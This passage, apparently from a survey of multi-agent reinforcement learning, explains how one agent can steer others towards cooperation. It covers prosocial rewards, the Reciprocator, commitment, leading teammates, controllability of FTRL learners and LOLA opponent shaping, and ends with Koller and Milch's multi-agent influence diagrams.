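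Prosocial rewards helped in all four games, but the benefit of changing just one agent varied. In both Escalation games, payoffs rose smoothly with prosociality, since there are many intermediate equilibria in which the agents cooperate for a little longer. In Harvest, one prosocial agent helped. Agents that move at random often pick mature plants by accident, so once one agent waits, the other can easily learn that waiting earns more reward.

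Making one agent prosocial had little effect in the Markov Stag Hunt. The stag chases the nearest agent, so during early exploration that agent tends to step on it alone, and even a prosocial agent then learns to stay away. Two prosocial agents did better because each also had a reason to save the other from being gored. In another version, where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it because they hardly ever reached it at the same moment. The theorem assumes that the partner will notice and copy a cooperative agent, but in these cases the agents rarely experienced cooperation.

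### Games that break the inequalities

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that being prosocial can hurt an agent if the game, or part of it, is not a Stag Hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, c is greater than h, so the first inequality fails. With the payoffs Babes and colleagues use, any agent with *a* above 1/4 always cooperates. A selfish partner exploits this by defecting, just as it would if the agent had a large bonus for cooperating.

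The inequalities can fail in other ways. If the agents already share a reward, making one prosocial doesn't change its utility. This is true of the teams that Liu and colleagues study, so PSI has to take its extra reward from a separate goal. Prosociality can also make the better equilibrium harder to reach. Suppose joint hunting pays 2, joint foraging pays 1, and in a mismatch the hunter gets 0 and the forager −1. The agent's threshold for hunting is 0.25 if it is selfish and 0.375 if *a* = 0.5, because the prosocial agent's utility includes the −1 its partner gets from foraging alone.

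Making an agent prosocial still has two drawbacks in a true Stag Hunt. When an agent has little influence on what others earn, adding their rewards to its own mostly adds noise and slows its learning. A prosocial agent also needs a partner that adapts. If the partner never stops foraging, an agent that keeps hunting in the example game earns −2 per round instead of 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents with *a* above 1/4 would both cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured the equivalent threshold for larger games by changing every agent's reward. Each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so with two agents *s* is 1 − *a*. They first trained the agents to be selfish, then lowered *s* step by step until the group reached its highest level of cooperation.

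In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some are left. Total reward averaged 208 when agents kept 46% of their rewards, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. In Clean Up, where seven agents must clean a river for apples to grow, the level was between 25% and 29%. At these levels an agent gives away most of what it earns but still values its own reward two to two and a half times as much as any other single agent's.

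Willis and colleagues also found that an agent in Commons Harvest does better by defecting, no matter how many of the others cooperate. If only one agent were rewarded for the others' success, the others would exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In a third game, with five agents and four kinds of mushroom, no amount of reward sharing helped. Selfish agents would already have done best by picking the mushrooms that benefit everyone, but the algorithm didn't discover this unless it started with one player and added the others gradually.

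### One agent that rewards and punishes

If the trouble with a prosocial agent is that others can exploit it, the designer can give it a reward for responding to how they behave. The Reciprocator of Zhou and colleagues keeps a running balance for its partner. The balance rises when the partner's action increases the Reciprocator's expected return and falls when the action reduces it. The Reciprocator's own effect on the partner counts in the other direction, so that it can settle a debt. At each step it receives an extra reward:

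extra reward = balance so far × effect of its current action on the partner's return

The Reciprocator gains by helping its partner when the balance is positive and by hurting it when the balance is negative. The partner's reward function doesn't change, but defecting now tends to lead to worse results.

Zhou and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which constant cooperation earns each agent −1 per round and constant defection −2. Two selfish learners averaged −1.98. When a Reciprocator met a selfish learner, the Reciprocator earned −1.03 and the learner −1.06. Two Reciprocators earned −1.06 each, so changing the second agent as well improved neither agent's result.

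Those figures come from a version in which the agents could calculate their expected rewards exactly. When they had to learn from sampled games, the Reciprocator still got its selfish partner to cooperate, but its own cooperation fluctuated. Once the partner's behaviour became predictable, the balance shrank towards zero, so the ordinary reward became the Reciprocator's main incentive and it began to exploit its partner. The partner then defected more often, which restored the Reciprocator's incentive to reciprocate.

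The method also worked in Coins, a grid game in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other agent takes one of its coins. A selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator came to pick up more of its own coins, and both agents earned positive rewards.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe a case where one agent changed a group of five. An inequity-averse agent loses reward when its earnings differ from those of the others. Hughes and colleagues compare the penalty for earning less to envy and the penalty for earning more to guilt. Since agents earn rewards at different times, the comparison uses a running total in which older rewards count for less.

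In their version of Harvest, which resembles Commons Harvest, agents can fine each other. A fine takes 1 from the sender and 50 from the target. One envious agent among the five kept the group from using up the apples by fining agents that took too many. This is steering through one agent's reward, but it depends on the game letting that agent punish others while losing little itself. The group also lost a large part of its earnings to fines.

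Envy had no such effect in Cleanup, their river-cleaning game. A fine can discourage an agent from picking an apple, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked there, since an agent that is ahead can close the gap by cleaning and letting others eat. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently. However, Hughes and colleagues report that guilty agents are easy to exploit, so most or all of the group must have the trait. In both games, the benefit disappeared when the penalty arrived late. The penalty seems to help largely because it gives agents an immediate signal of a long-term problem.

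### Gifts and social preferences for everyone

Other studies have changed every agent. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) leaves rewards as they are but lets each agent give the other 10 of its own points as part of its action. An agent that gives always loses 10 points, so no agent gives at an equilibrium without randomisation, and in a one-shot game the option to give doesn't change these equilibria. Wang and colleagues trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners with neural networks in each of several games, including the example game from the start of this section and two riskier versions.

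| Payoff for hunting alone | Joint hunting without gifts | Joint hunting with gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped in the riskier games but were slightly harmful in the example game, perhaps because extra actions make exploration harder. The benefit must come from how gifts affect learning before the agents give them up. Wang and colleagues say instead that gifts make hunting less risky, but in a one-shot game the partner chooses its gift without seeing what the agent does. The agent therefore receives the gift whether it hunts or forages, and its switching threshold doesn't change.

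Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, describes how an agent wants rewards to be divided. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) represents the division as an angle whose tangent is the others' typical reward divided by the agent's own. Equal rewards give 45°, and an agent that earns 4 while the others average 1 has an angle of 14°. The agent has a target angle, and *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes the method as penalizing the agent based on how far the actual angle is from the target. Unlike a prosocial agent, it can reduce this penalty by earning less, even if nobody else gains.

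All of these rewards except gifts require an agent to know what the others earn, and a designer who controls one agent among strangers may not have that information. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, suggest that each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then apply the same model to those of the others. The agent then estimates what it would have earned in their place, which equals their actual reward only if all the agents value the same things.

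Mohamed and colleagues used these estimates for prosocial rewards, inequity aversion and a form of social value orientation that uses a weighted sum of rewards instead of an angle penalty. In Clean Up and in Escape Room, where some agents must pull a costly lever so that others can leave, the best agents with estimates matched those that saw the true rewards. With inequity aversion in Clean Up, the agents with estimates produced more in total than those that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, the true rewards gave the highest total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. Because every agent in these groups had the same kind of social preference, the experiments do not show whether one such agent could change a group of selfish learners. That agent would also need to see the others' observations and actions during training,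 which independent learners do not normally share.

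## Steering the others through one agent's behaviour

A designer who changes an agent's reward still has to wait for that agent to learn the intended behaviour. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the prosocial agent learned to stay away from the stag instead. Setting the agent's policy directly avoids this problem, because the agent can cooperate from the first round. This approach leaves everyone's rewards unchanged, but the designer has to find a policy for that one agent that leads the others to learn the preferred behaviour.

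### Committing to the good action

The simplest policy is to cooperate whatever the others do. Game theorists study commitment to a policy as a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to its policy before the other players, the followers, act. The followers know the policy and play their best response to it.

Suppose company A leads in the warehouse game and commits to optimising space with probability u. A can make optimising space company B's best response by setting u above B's switching threshold, which is 0.4 in the original game and 0.625 in the harder one. Committing fully (u = 1) is also best for A, because once B optimises space, A earns 9u + 6(1 − u) = 6 + 3u, which increases with u.

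Committing an agent to a fixed policy can produce the same outcomes as giving it an unlimited bonus for following that policy, because the other agents see the same behaviour in both cases. Commitment cannot bring about mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but in the concert game, the agent that commits first gets to hear its favourite composer.

In a repeated game, the leader can commit to a rule instead of an action, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. With the payoffs of Babes and colleagues and a discount factor of 0.9, a partner that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player earns a total of 30. One that always defects earns 4 + 9 = 13, and one that alternates, starting with defection, earns about 21. Cooperating is therefore the partner's best response, which the leader could not achieve with any fixed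 action.

Liu and colleagues' pre-strategy intervention comes from the same idea. They took the concept from work on causal models of games, where researchers use it to work out what would happen if some agents committed to a policy before the others decided.

However, a learner has to infer the leader's policy from what the leader does. In the earlier example, B is 30% confident that A will optimise space and moves its belief a tenth of the way towards what it just saw. If A is committed, B's belief passes 0.4 after two rounds in the original game. A loses 2 in each of those rounds compared with staying at (5,5), and recovers the loss in the first round of cooperation. B needs six rounds in the harder game, where A gave up too early without commitment and the pair ended at (5,5). If A is committed, it loses 30 in total and then gains 4 per round, so it has more than recovered its loss by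 the eighth round after B joins.

*Responding to Promises* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2024) studies a leader that faces this problem without knowing what its followers want. The followers respond to an aggregate of the leader's past commitments as well as the current one, and they are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. The leader's regret is how much less it earns than it would have with the best fixed commitment. Over T rounds, the paper's algorithms keep regret to the order of √T when followers consider only the current commitment, and √(BT) when they remember the last B, so the bound doubles when followers remember four times as many commitments.

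### Leading a teammate that remembers

A leader can sometimes lose less payoff by playing other actions first than by switching straight to the preferred one. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) considers two agents that share a payoff but have never coordinated, such as rescue robots from different manufacturers. The designer controls only the leader. The teammate looks at the leader's last few actions, assumes the leader will keep choosing actions in the same proportions, and plays the best response. In the paper's main example, each agent has three actions.

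| | Teammate plays b0 | Teammate plays b1 | Teammate plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader plays a1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader plays a2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair has been playing (a0, b0), and the leader wants to reach (a2, b2). Suppose the teammate remembers one action. If the leader switches to a2 immediately, the team earns 0 once and 40 from then on. If it plays a1 first, the team earns 10, then 33, and 40 from then on. Stone and colleagues define the cost of a route as the total shortfall from the best payoff, including the opening round at (a0, b0). The detour therefore has a lower cost (15 + 30 + 7 = 52) than the direct route (15 + 40 = 55).

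With a memory of three actions, the leader has to play a2 twice before the teammate moves to b2, at a total cost of 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. The detour now takes two rounds of a1 and three of a2 before the teammate reaches b2, at a total cost of 15 + 60 + 21 = 96, so the direct route still costs less, by 1. Stone and colleagues give the detour's cost as 106 because their sum uses 25 instead of 15 for the opening round.

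Their algorithm finds the route with the smallest total shortfall by working backwards from the best outcome. It first finds the joint actions from which the leader can reach that outcome in one round, then in two, and so on. At each stage, it calculates a route's total shortfall by adding the current shortfall to the smallest total possible from the next joint action. When the teammate remembers one action, the leader never needs to repeat an action, since it could skip the rounds in between. The search can therefore stop after a number of rounds equal to the smaller of the two agents' action counts, and the running time grows only with the cube of the number of actions.

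Longer memories make the problem much larger, because the algorithm must consider every sequence of remembered actions. In under 30 seconds on a 1 GHz laptop, it solved games with 60 actions per agent when the teammate remembered one action, 9 when it remembered three, and 4 when it remembered five. The routes also become longer. Stone and colleagues construct games with d actions per agent in which the optimal route takes (d − 1) × memory + 1 rounds, and they conjecture that this is the maximum.

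The researchers generated 1,000 random games of each size to see how often detours matter. With a memory of one, a detour was the best route from at least one starting point in 44 of the games with three actions per agent and in 928 of the games with ten.

Each company in the warehouse game has only two actions, so A, the leader, can't take a detour through a third. If company B best-responds to A's last few actions, A has to optimise space until space makes up more than 40% of the actions B remembers, or 62.5% in the harder game. The table shows how many rounds this takes and how much A loses compared with staying at (5,5), assuming that B has only seen A optimise speed before then.

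| B's memory | Original game: rounds | Loss to A | Harder game: rounds | Loss to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| 20 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 65 |
| 100 | 41 | 82 | 63 | 315 |

The loss is roughly p* × memory × (m − g), where m − g is again what an agent loses per round by cooperating alone. A high threshold therefore adds more to the loss when the penalty is heavy. In the games of Stone and colleagues, the whole team bears this loss, whereas here A bears it alone.

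A teammate that sometimes acts at random affects which outcome the leader should aim for, as well as how it should get there. The leader then needs an action with a reasonably high payoff whatever the teammate does. In one example with four actions each, the leader should aim for the outcome worth 100 if the teammate acts randomly up to 30% of the time. At 40%, it should aim for an outcome worth 99, because the leader's action for that outcome has higher payoffs when the teammate does something else.

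### Several teammates

A leader can always reach the best shared payoff with one best-responding teammate, but not always with two. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) shows this with a small example. The leader chooses between a0 and a1, while teammates B and C each respond to what the other two agents did in the last round.

| | C plays c0 | C plays c1 |
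|---|---|---|
| Leader a0, B plays b0 | 5 | 2 |
| Leader a0, B plays b1 | 1 | 4 |
| Leader a1, B plays b0 | 8 | 6 |
| Leader a1, B plays b1 | 4 | 20 |

The team starts at (a0, b0, c0). Whichever action the leader takes, B's best response to c0 is b0, and C's best response to b0 is c0. Neither teammate switches, so the leader can raise the payoff from 5 to 8 but not to 20. If the designer also controlled B, only C would be left to respond, and the team could reach 20. In general, though, two best-responding teammates can prevent each other from switching in this way, however many leaders there are.

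Agmon and Stone therefore look for the best pattern that the leader can reach, which may be a repeating cycle of joint actions. They draw a graph with a node for every joint action and an arrow for every move the leader can cause. Standard algorithms then find the cycle with the best average payoff and the path to it that loses the least payoff. The running time is polynomial in the number of joint actions, but that number grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions.

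Longer memories in teammates don't consistently help or hurt the leader. Agmon and Stone give one game in which the leader can bring teammates to the best outcome when they remember two rounds but not when they remember one, and another in which the opposite is true.

They also prove that even with a single teammate, finding the length of the optimal route is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They state the theorem for any memory of two or more, but the proof uses a teammate whose memory grows with the size of the game. The difficulty comes from long memories, because if the memory stays at two, the graph remains small enough for an ordinary shortest-path search.

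### Learners as a system to control

The teammates above jump from one action to another, but many learning algorithms change an agent's behaviour gradually. One large family is called follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL). (The "leader" in this name is the action with the best record so far and has nothing to do with Stackelberg.) An FTRL learner keeps a score yᵢ for each action i, equal to the total payoff that the action would have earned up to now. It then chooses the probabilities x that maximise

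x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … − h(x)

where h, the regulariser, is a penalty that keeps the learner from putting all its probability on the highest score. With a common choice of h, based on entropy, each action's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, treat such a learner as a control system. The state is the learner's probabilities, and the control input is the mixed strategy of the other player, the controller. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and it is fully mixed if none of them is zero. The controller can change its strategy at any moment, but it cannot change the payoffs or pay the learner.

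The system is controllable if the controller can bring the learner from any fully mixed strategy to any other. Let A be the learner's payoff matrix, with a row for each of its n actions and a column for each of the controller's. Zhang and colleagues prove that a game with one learner is controllable exactly when it meets two conditions:

- **Indifference:** the controller has a fully mixed strategy that gives all the learner's actions the same expected payoff.
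- **Rank:** after subtracting from each column of A its average, the matrix has rank n − 1.

The proof uses the fact that the learner's behaviour depends only on the differences between its scores. The rank condition lets the controller influence all these differences independently, and the indifference condition lets it push each one up or down. If the controller can hold the scores level with a fully mixed strategy, it can shift its probabilities slightly to raise or lower any difference. If it has no such strategy, some combination of the scores can never fall, so the controller can't undo any increase in it.

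### A Stag Hunt and a prisoner's dilemma

In a game where each player has two actions, the criterion reduces to whether the learner has a switching threshold strictly between 0 and 1. The table applies this criterion to three games from earlier sections. Here u is now the probability that the controller cooperates, and the learner's advantage is its expected payoff from cooperating minus its expected payoff from the alternative.

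| Game | Learner's advantage from cooperating | Indifferent at | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (hunting alone pays −2) | 4u − 3 | u = 0.75 | Yes |
| Harder warehouse game | 8u − 5 | u = 0.625 | Yes |
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | −1 | never | No |

For the Stag Hunt, the learner's payoffs are 2 and −2 for hunting and 1 and 1 for foraging. Subtracting the column averages of 1.5 and −0.5 leaves a first row of 0.5 and −1.5 and a second row with the opposite signs. This matrix has rank 1, as the criterion requires when n = 2. The prisoner's dilemma also passes the rank test but fails the indifference condition, because the learner's score for defecting rises relative to its score for cooperating at the same rate whatever the controller does.

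In the Stag Hunt, steering a learner towards hunting takes longer than steering it back to foraging. A controller that always hunts moves the difference between the learner's scores by 1 per unit of time, while one that always forages moves it back by 3. A learner with the entropy regulariser therefore needs about 4.4 units of time to go from hunting 10% of the time to 90%, and about 1.5 to go back. During the move towards hunting, the controller's payoff averages 0 per unit of time, compared with 1 from foraging. The theorem doesn't account for this lost payoff, since it concerns only which states the controller can reach.

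The theorem also requires more than a designer usually needs. A learner whose best action is always to cooperate fails the indifference condition, although it needs no steering. Even a controllable learner never cooperates with probability exactly 1 if it uses the entropy regulariser, so the controller can only bring it arbitrarily close to joint hunting.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes controllable if the two agents choose between rules for a whole repeated game. Let the learner choose between always cooperating and always defecting, and let the controller choose between tit-for-tat and always defecting. With the earlier payoffs and discount factor, scaled to an average per round, the learner earns:

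| | Controller plays tit-for-tat | Controller always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner always cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner always defects | 1.3 | 1 |

The learner's payoffs now have the structure of a Stag Hunt. The learner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when the controller plays tit-for-tat about 37% of the time, and cooperation is the better choice when the controller plays it more often.

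### Rock-Paper-Scissors and larger groups

Zhang and colleagues use Rock-Paper-Scissors as their main example with one learner. A controller that plays each action a third of the time makes the learner indifferent, and the adjusted matrix has rank 2, so the controller can bring the learner to any mix of the three actions. They then raise the learner's payoff from 0 to 3 when both play scissors. The controller can now make the learner indifferent only by playing rock two thirds of the time, scissors one third and paper never. Since this strategy isn't fully mixed, the game is no longer controllable.

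Rock now earns the learner less than the average of paper and scissors when the controller plays paper, and exactly that average otherwise, so the controller can no longer raise rock's score relative to that average. If a learner with the entropy regulariser starts by playing each action equally often, no opponent can make it play rock more than a third of the time.

For several learners, Zhang and colleagues prove two sufficient conditions. Both contain a more general version of the rank condition, which also counts the effects of combined manoeuvres. A controller can push the group one way, then another, and then reverse both pushes in turn. This may leave the learners in a state that neither push could produce, just as a driver can move a car sideways by combining steering with driving forwards and backwards. Together, the pushes and manoeuvres have to cover every direction in which the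 group's strategies can change. The group is then controllable if either of the following is also true:

- The controller has a fully mixed strategy that makes every learner indifferent, whatever the other learners do.
- When the controller plays all its actions equally often, the learners' strategies move in loops and return to where they started.

In an example of the first case, a controller with three actions faces three learners with two actions each. The controller has only two free probabilities, yet it can steer all three learners because the third learner's payoffs depend on what the other two do. In an example of the second case, two learners play a zero-sum game, and the controller chooses between three sets of payoffs. The learners' strategies cycle when left alone, so the controller can wait for the cycle to bring them to where it wants them.

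Neither condition holds in a larger version of the harder warehouse game, where three companies each earn the average of their payoffs against the other two. Company B's advantage from optimising space is then 4u + 4x − 5, where u is the probability that the controller A optimises space and x is the probability that company C does. The value of u that makes B indifferent changes with x, and the learners head towards an equilibrium rather than cycling. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them doesn't by itself rule out steering. But if B and C both optimise space less than 25% of the time, the advantage is negative for both even when A always optimises space. Both then learn to optimise space even less often, and A can't stop them. As in Agmon and Stone's example, each learner's behaviour keeps the other in the bad equilibrium, which is why studies of larger groups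 examine how big a committed minority has to be.

Controllability isn't always desirable for the learners. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trader could steer its competitors' pricing algorithms towards prices that suit the trader.

### Opponent shaping

A controller can also learn how to steer. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent takes into account how its own policy will affect the other agent's next learning step. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the agents are not adversaries.

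Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. An ordinary policy-gradient learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the step that the other agent is about to take, and η is its learning rate. The step depends on θ₁, because agent 1's policy affects what agent 2 has to gain by changing. Differentiating through it, and assuming that the step is small, gives the LOLA update. With one parameter per agent, it is

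change in θ₁ = δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

where δ is agent 1's own learning rate. The first term is the ordinary update. The second multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can influence that change.

In the harder warehouse game, let u and q be the probabilities that A and B optimise space. The expression in square brackets for company A is then

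8q − 5 + 8η(1 + 8u)

When both probabilities are 0.5, this equals −1 + 40η. An ordinary learner moves towards speed, but a LOLA agent moves towards optimising space if η is above 0.025. With both learning rates at 0.1, B's probability dips to 0.4, then rises to 1 within four steps, so the pair reaches (9,9). Two ordinary learners starting from the same point would reach (5,5).

At (5,5), where both probabilities are 0, the expression is −5 + 8η, so the LOLA agent stays with speed unless η is above 0.625, a very large learning step. It looks only one learning step ahead, and one step by B does not make up for A's loss from optimising space alone. A committed leader would accept several bad rounds to leave the bad equilibrium. In this game, LOLA therefore enlarges the basin of the good equilibrium but does not remove the bad equilibrium.

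In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the second term of the update is zero because the shaper does not influence the learner's next step. The game fails the criterion of Zhang and colleagues for the same reason.

Foerster and colleagues therefore used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent gets −1 per round if both always cooperate and −2 if both always defect. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table gives the average reward per round, with later rounds discounted, for agents that could calculate their gradients exactly.

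| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA agent and ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |

One shaper raised the pair's average from −1.99 to −1.41, almost 60% of the way to full cooperation. It also earned more than its partner. The agents' rewards in this game differ only when one defects and the other cooperates, so the shaper must have exploited its partner more often than the partner exploited it. A LOLA agent pursues its own return, which matters to a designer who wants mutual cooperation. The Reciprocator of Zhou and colleagues came closer to full cooperation with an ordinary learner in a game with the same payoffs for constant cooperation and constant defection, although differences in training may explain part of the gap.

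In a tournament against several other types of learner, including Q-learners, LOLA had the highest average return in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It finished near the middle in matching pennies, where one agent's gain is the other's loss.

The remaining experiments used pairs of LOLA agents, so they show how well the method works with less information but not what one shaper can achieve. In the Coins game, ordinary learners picked up coins of either colour. LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time when they could see each other's policy parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate those parameters from behaviour.

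### Later shaping methods

Much of the later work studies agents that try to shape each other. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to agents that push ahead because each expects the other to adapt. Its method, SOS, combines LOLA with a more stable rule that anticipates the other agent's learning step without trying to influence it. *COLA* (2022) addresses the inconsistency behind this behaviour. Each LOLA agent assumes the other is an ordinary learner, even when both use LOLA. A single shaper among ordinary learners doesn't have this problem, since its assumption is correct. It can still misjudge how fast they learn, and in the warehouse calculation the learning rate η determines whether A cooperates.

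*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) limits how far each update changes the agent's behaviour, instead of its parameters. *LOQA* (2024) replaces the assumption about gradient steps with the assumption that the other agent picks actions according to their estimated values, as a Q-learner does. Its shaper tries to influence those estimates.

### What the controlled agent has to know

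All these methods rely on some knowledge of the other agents, and the more precisely a method steers, the more it needs.

| Method | What it needs to know about the others |
|---|---|
| Full commitment to the good action | That it is their best response to follow, and that they will go on learning |
| Leading a teammate (Stone and colleagues) | The payoffs, how many actions the teammate remembers and how often it acts at random |
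| Controlling an FTRL learner (Zhang and colleagues) | The learner's payoffs to check the criterion; its current strategy and regulariser to carry out the steering |
| LOLA (Foerster and colleagues) | The learner's payoffs and learning rate, and its policy parameters or an estimate of them |

In some games, full commitment takes longer or loses more payoff than a well-planned sequence of actions, but the leader doesn't need a model of how the others learn. The commitment has to last long enough, however, and a leader that doesn't know the followers' memory can't tell whether they are slow to follow or never will.

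Agmon and Stone calculate the effect of a wrong assumption about the teammate. In their example, the leader considers three types of teammate equally likely: a best-responding agent, a second leader that realises the first is leading too, and a second leader that mistakes the first for a follower. Planning for a best-responding agent has the lowest expected cost, 14, and a cost of at most 17 if the assumption is wrong. Planning for the third type has an expected cost of 18.6 and a maximum cost of 28.

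Even when an agent knows exactly how a learner will respond, it can be hard to find the actions that maximise the agent's own total reward. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) studies this problem for a learner that uses Hedge, the round-by-round version of FTRL with the entropy regulariser. Hedge is a no-regret algorithm, meaning that over time the learner does about as well per round as it would have with the best single action. The paper proves that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely, no algorithm can always find a near-optimal sequence of actions in time polynomial in the number of rounds. The proof shows that such an algorithm could also solve a hard version of the travelling salesman problem.

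*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) bases its hardness proof on a different problem, that of finding a large set of points in a network with no two directly connected. An earlier version of the proof also used the travelling salesman problem but needed an extra assumption about the learner.

These results concern the worst case in large games and an agent that wants to earn as much as possible along the way. Checking only whether one agent can steer a single FTRL learner to a given mix of actions is far easier, because the criterion of Zhang and colleagues requires only linear algebra. In the warehouse, the designer can work out the whole route by hand.

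## Strategic relevance: whose decision depends on whose

In the warehouse, company A cannot choose well without some idea of how company B chooses, and B has the same problem with A. If the dependence ran only one way, A could settle on a policy first and B could then respond to it. Liu and colleagues argue that guiding one agent changes a group's mutual dependence into one-way dependence, and that agents that learn independently should therefore do better. They base this argument on a type of graph that shows which decisions depend on which.

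### Drawing a game as a graph

Koller and Milch introduced the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), a graph of the decisions, chance events and payoffs in a game, in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001; journal version 2003). In their first example, Alice is thinking of building a patio, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks her view of the ocean. She can poison the tree, which takes some effort and may make it sick. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether a doctor has come but not how healthy the tree is.

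A MAID of this story has three kinds of node:

- **Decision nodes** are the choices: whether Alice poisons the tree, whether Bob calls the doctor and whether Alice builds the patio.
- **Chance nodes** are events that no agent chooses: whether the tree gets sick and whether it dies.
- **Utility nodes** are what each agent gains or loses. Alice pays for the poisoning in effort and values a patio more if the tree is dead. Bob pays the doctor and wants a living tree.

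An arrow into a chance or utility node comes from something that affects it. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, so the agent knows the value of the node it comes from when it decides. For example, Bob's decision has an information link from the tree's sickness but not from the poisoning. No arrows lead out of a utility node, and an agent's total utility is the sum of its own utility nodes.

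A decision rule gives the probability of each action for every combination of things the agent might know when it decides. "Call the doctor if the tree is sick" is a decision rule. An agent's policy consists of the rules for all its decisions. Once every decision has a rule, the diagram determines how likely each outcome is, and therefore each agent's expected utility. Fixing the rule for a decision turns it into a chance node, since the agent no longer has a choice to make there.

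### When one decision relies on another

Koller and Milch say that decision D relies on decision D′, or that D′ is strategically relevant to D, if changing only the rule at D′ can make an optimal rule at D suboptimal. In the warehouse, each company's best choice depends on how likely the other is to optimise space, so each decision relies on the other.

The definition concerns rules, not actions. Suppose Alice sees the doctor arrive. She can infer that the tree is sick if Bob calls a doctor only when it is, but she learns nothing from the visit if he calls one every autumn. So she needs to know Bob's rule even though she has seen what he did. She doesn't need to know her own rule for poisoning the tree, because she remembers whether she poisoned it.

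Koller and Milch's test for relevance, called s-reachability, needs only the graph. To check whether D′ is relevant to D:

1. Find the utility nodes of the agent deciding at D that its decision can affect.
2. Add a new node with an arrow into D′. It represents the choice of rule at D′.
3. Mark as known the decision D itself and everything the agent knows when making it.
4. Look for an active path from the new node to any of those utility nodes. If there is one, D′ is s-reachable from D.

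A path can follow arrows in either direction, and it is active if information can pass along it. A known node normally blocks a path. But if two arrows on the path point into a node, that node blocks the path unless the agent knows it or something downstream of it. The doctor's visit is such a node because it depends on both Bob's rule and the tree's health. These are unrelated until Alice knows whether the doctor came, but after that, what she believes about one affects what she should believe about the other.

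| Decision | Relies on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob: call the doctor | Neither of Alice's decisions | He sees whether the tree is sick, and the patio doesn't affect him |
| Alice: build the patio | Bob's decision | She has to interpret the doctor's visit |
| Alice: poison the tree | Bob's decision and her own later one | Both affect what she gains from the poison |

Liu and colleagues use the same story in an appendix but say that the poisoning is relevant to the patio, because Alice must consider whether she has already poisoned the tree. This confuses the action with the rule for choosing it. Alice remembers the action, so its node is known and blocks the only path from the rule.

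Koller and Milch prove that if D′ is not s-reachable from D, then D does not rely on D′ in any game with that graph. If D′ is s-reachable from D, then D relies on it in at least one game with that graph, but perhaps not in the game at hand. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each agent's payoff depends on both actions, so each decision is s-reachable from the other. But defecting is always best, so neither agent needs to know the other's rule. The graph contains no payoffs, so the test gives the same result for this game as for the warehouse.

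### Solving a game one decision at a time

The relevance graph has only the decisions as nodes, with an arrow from D′ to D wherever D relies on D′. This direction follows Liu and colleagues; Koller and Milch (2001) drew the arrows the other way. In the tree example, arrows lead from Bob's decision to both of Alice's, and from her patio decision to her poisoning decision.

This graph is acyclic, meaning that no route along the arrows returns to its start. Bob's decision doesn't rely on any other decision, so he can find his best rule first. Alice can then find her best rule for the patio, and after that her best rule for the poison. At each step, one agent optimises one decision, and every rule that decision relies on is already settled. Koller and Milch prove that the resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium if the agents never forget what they knew or did.

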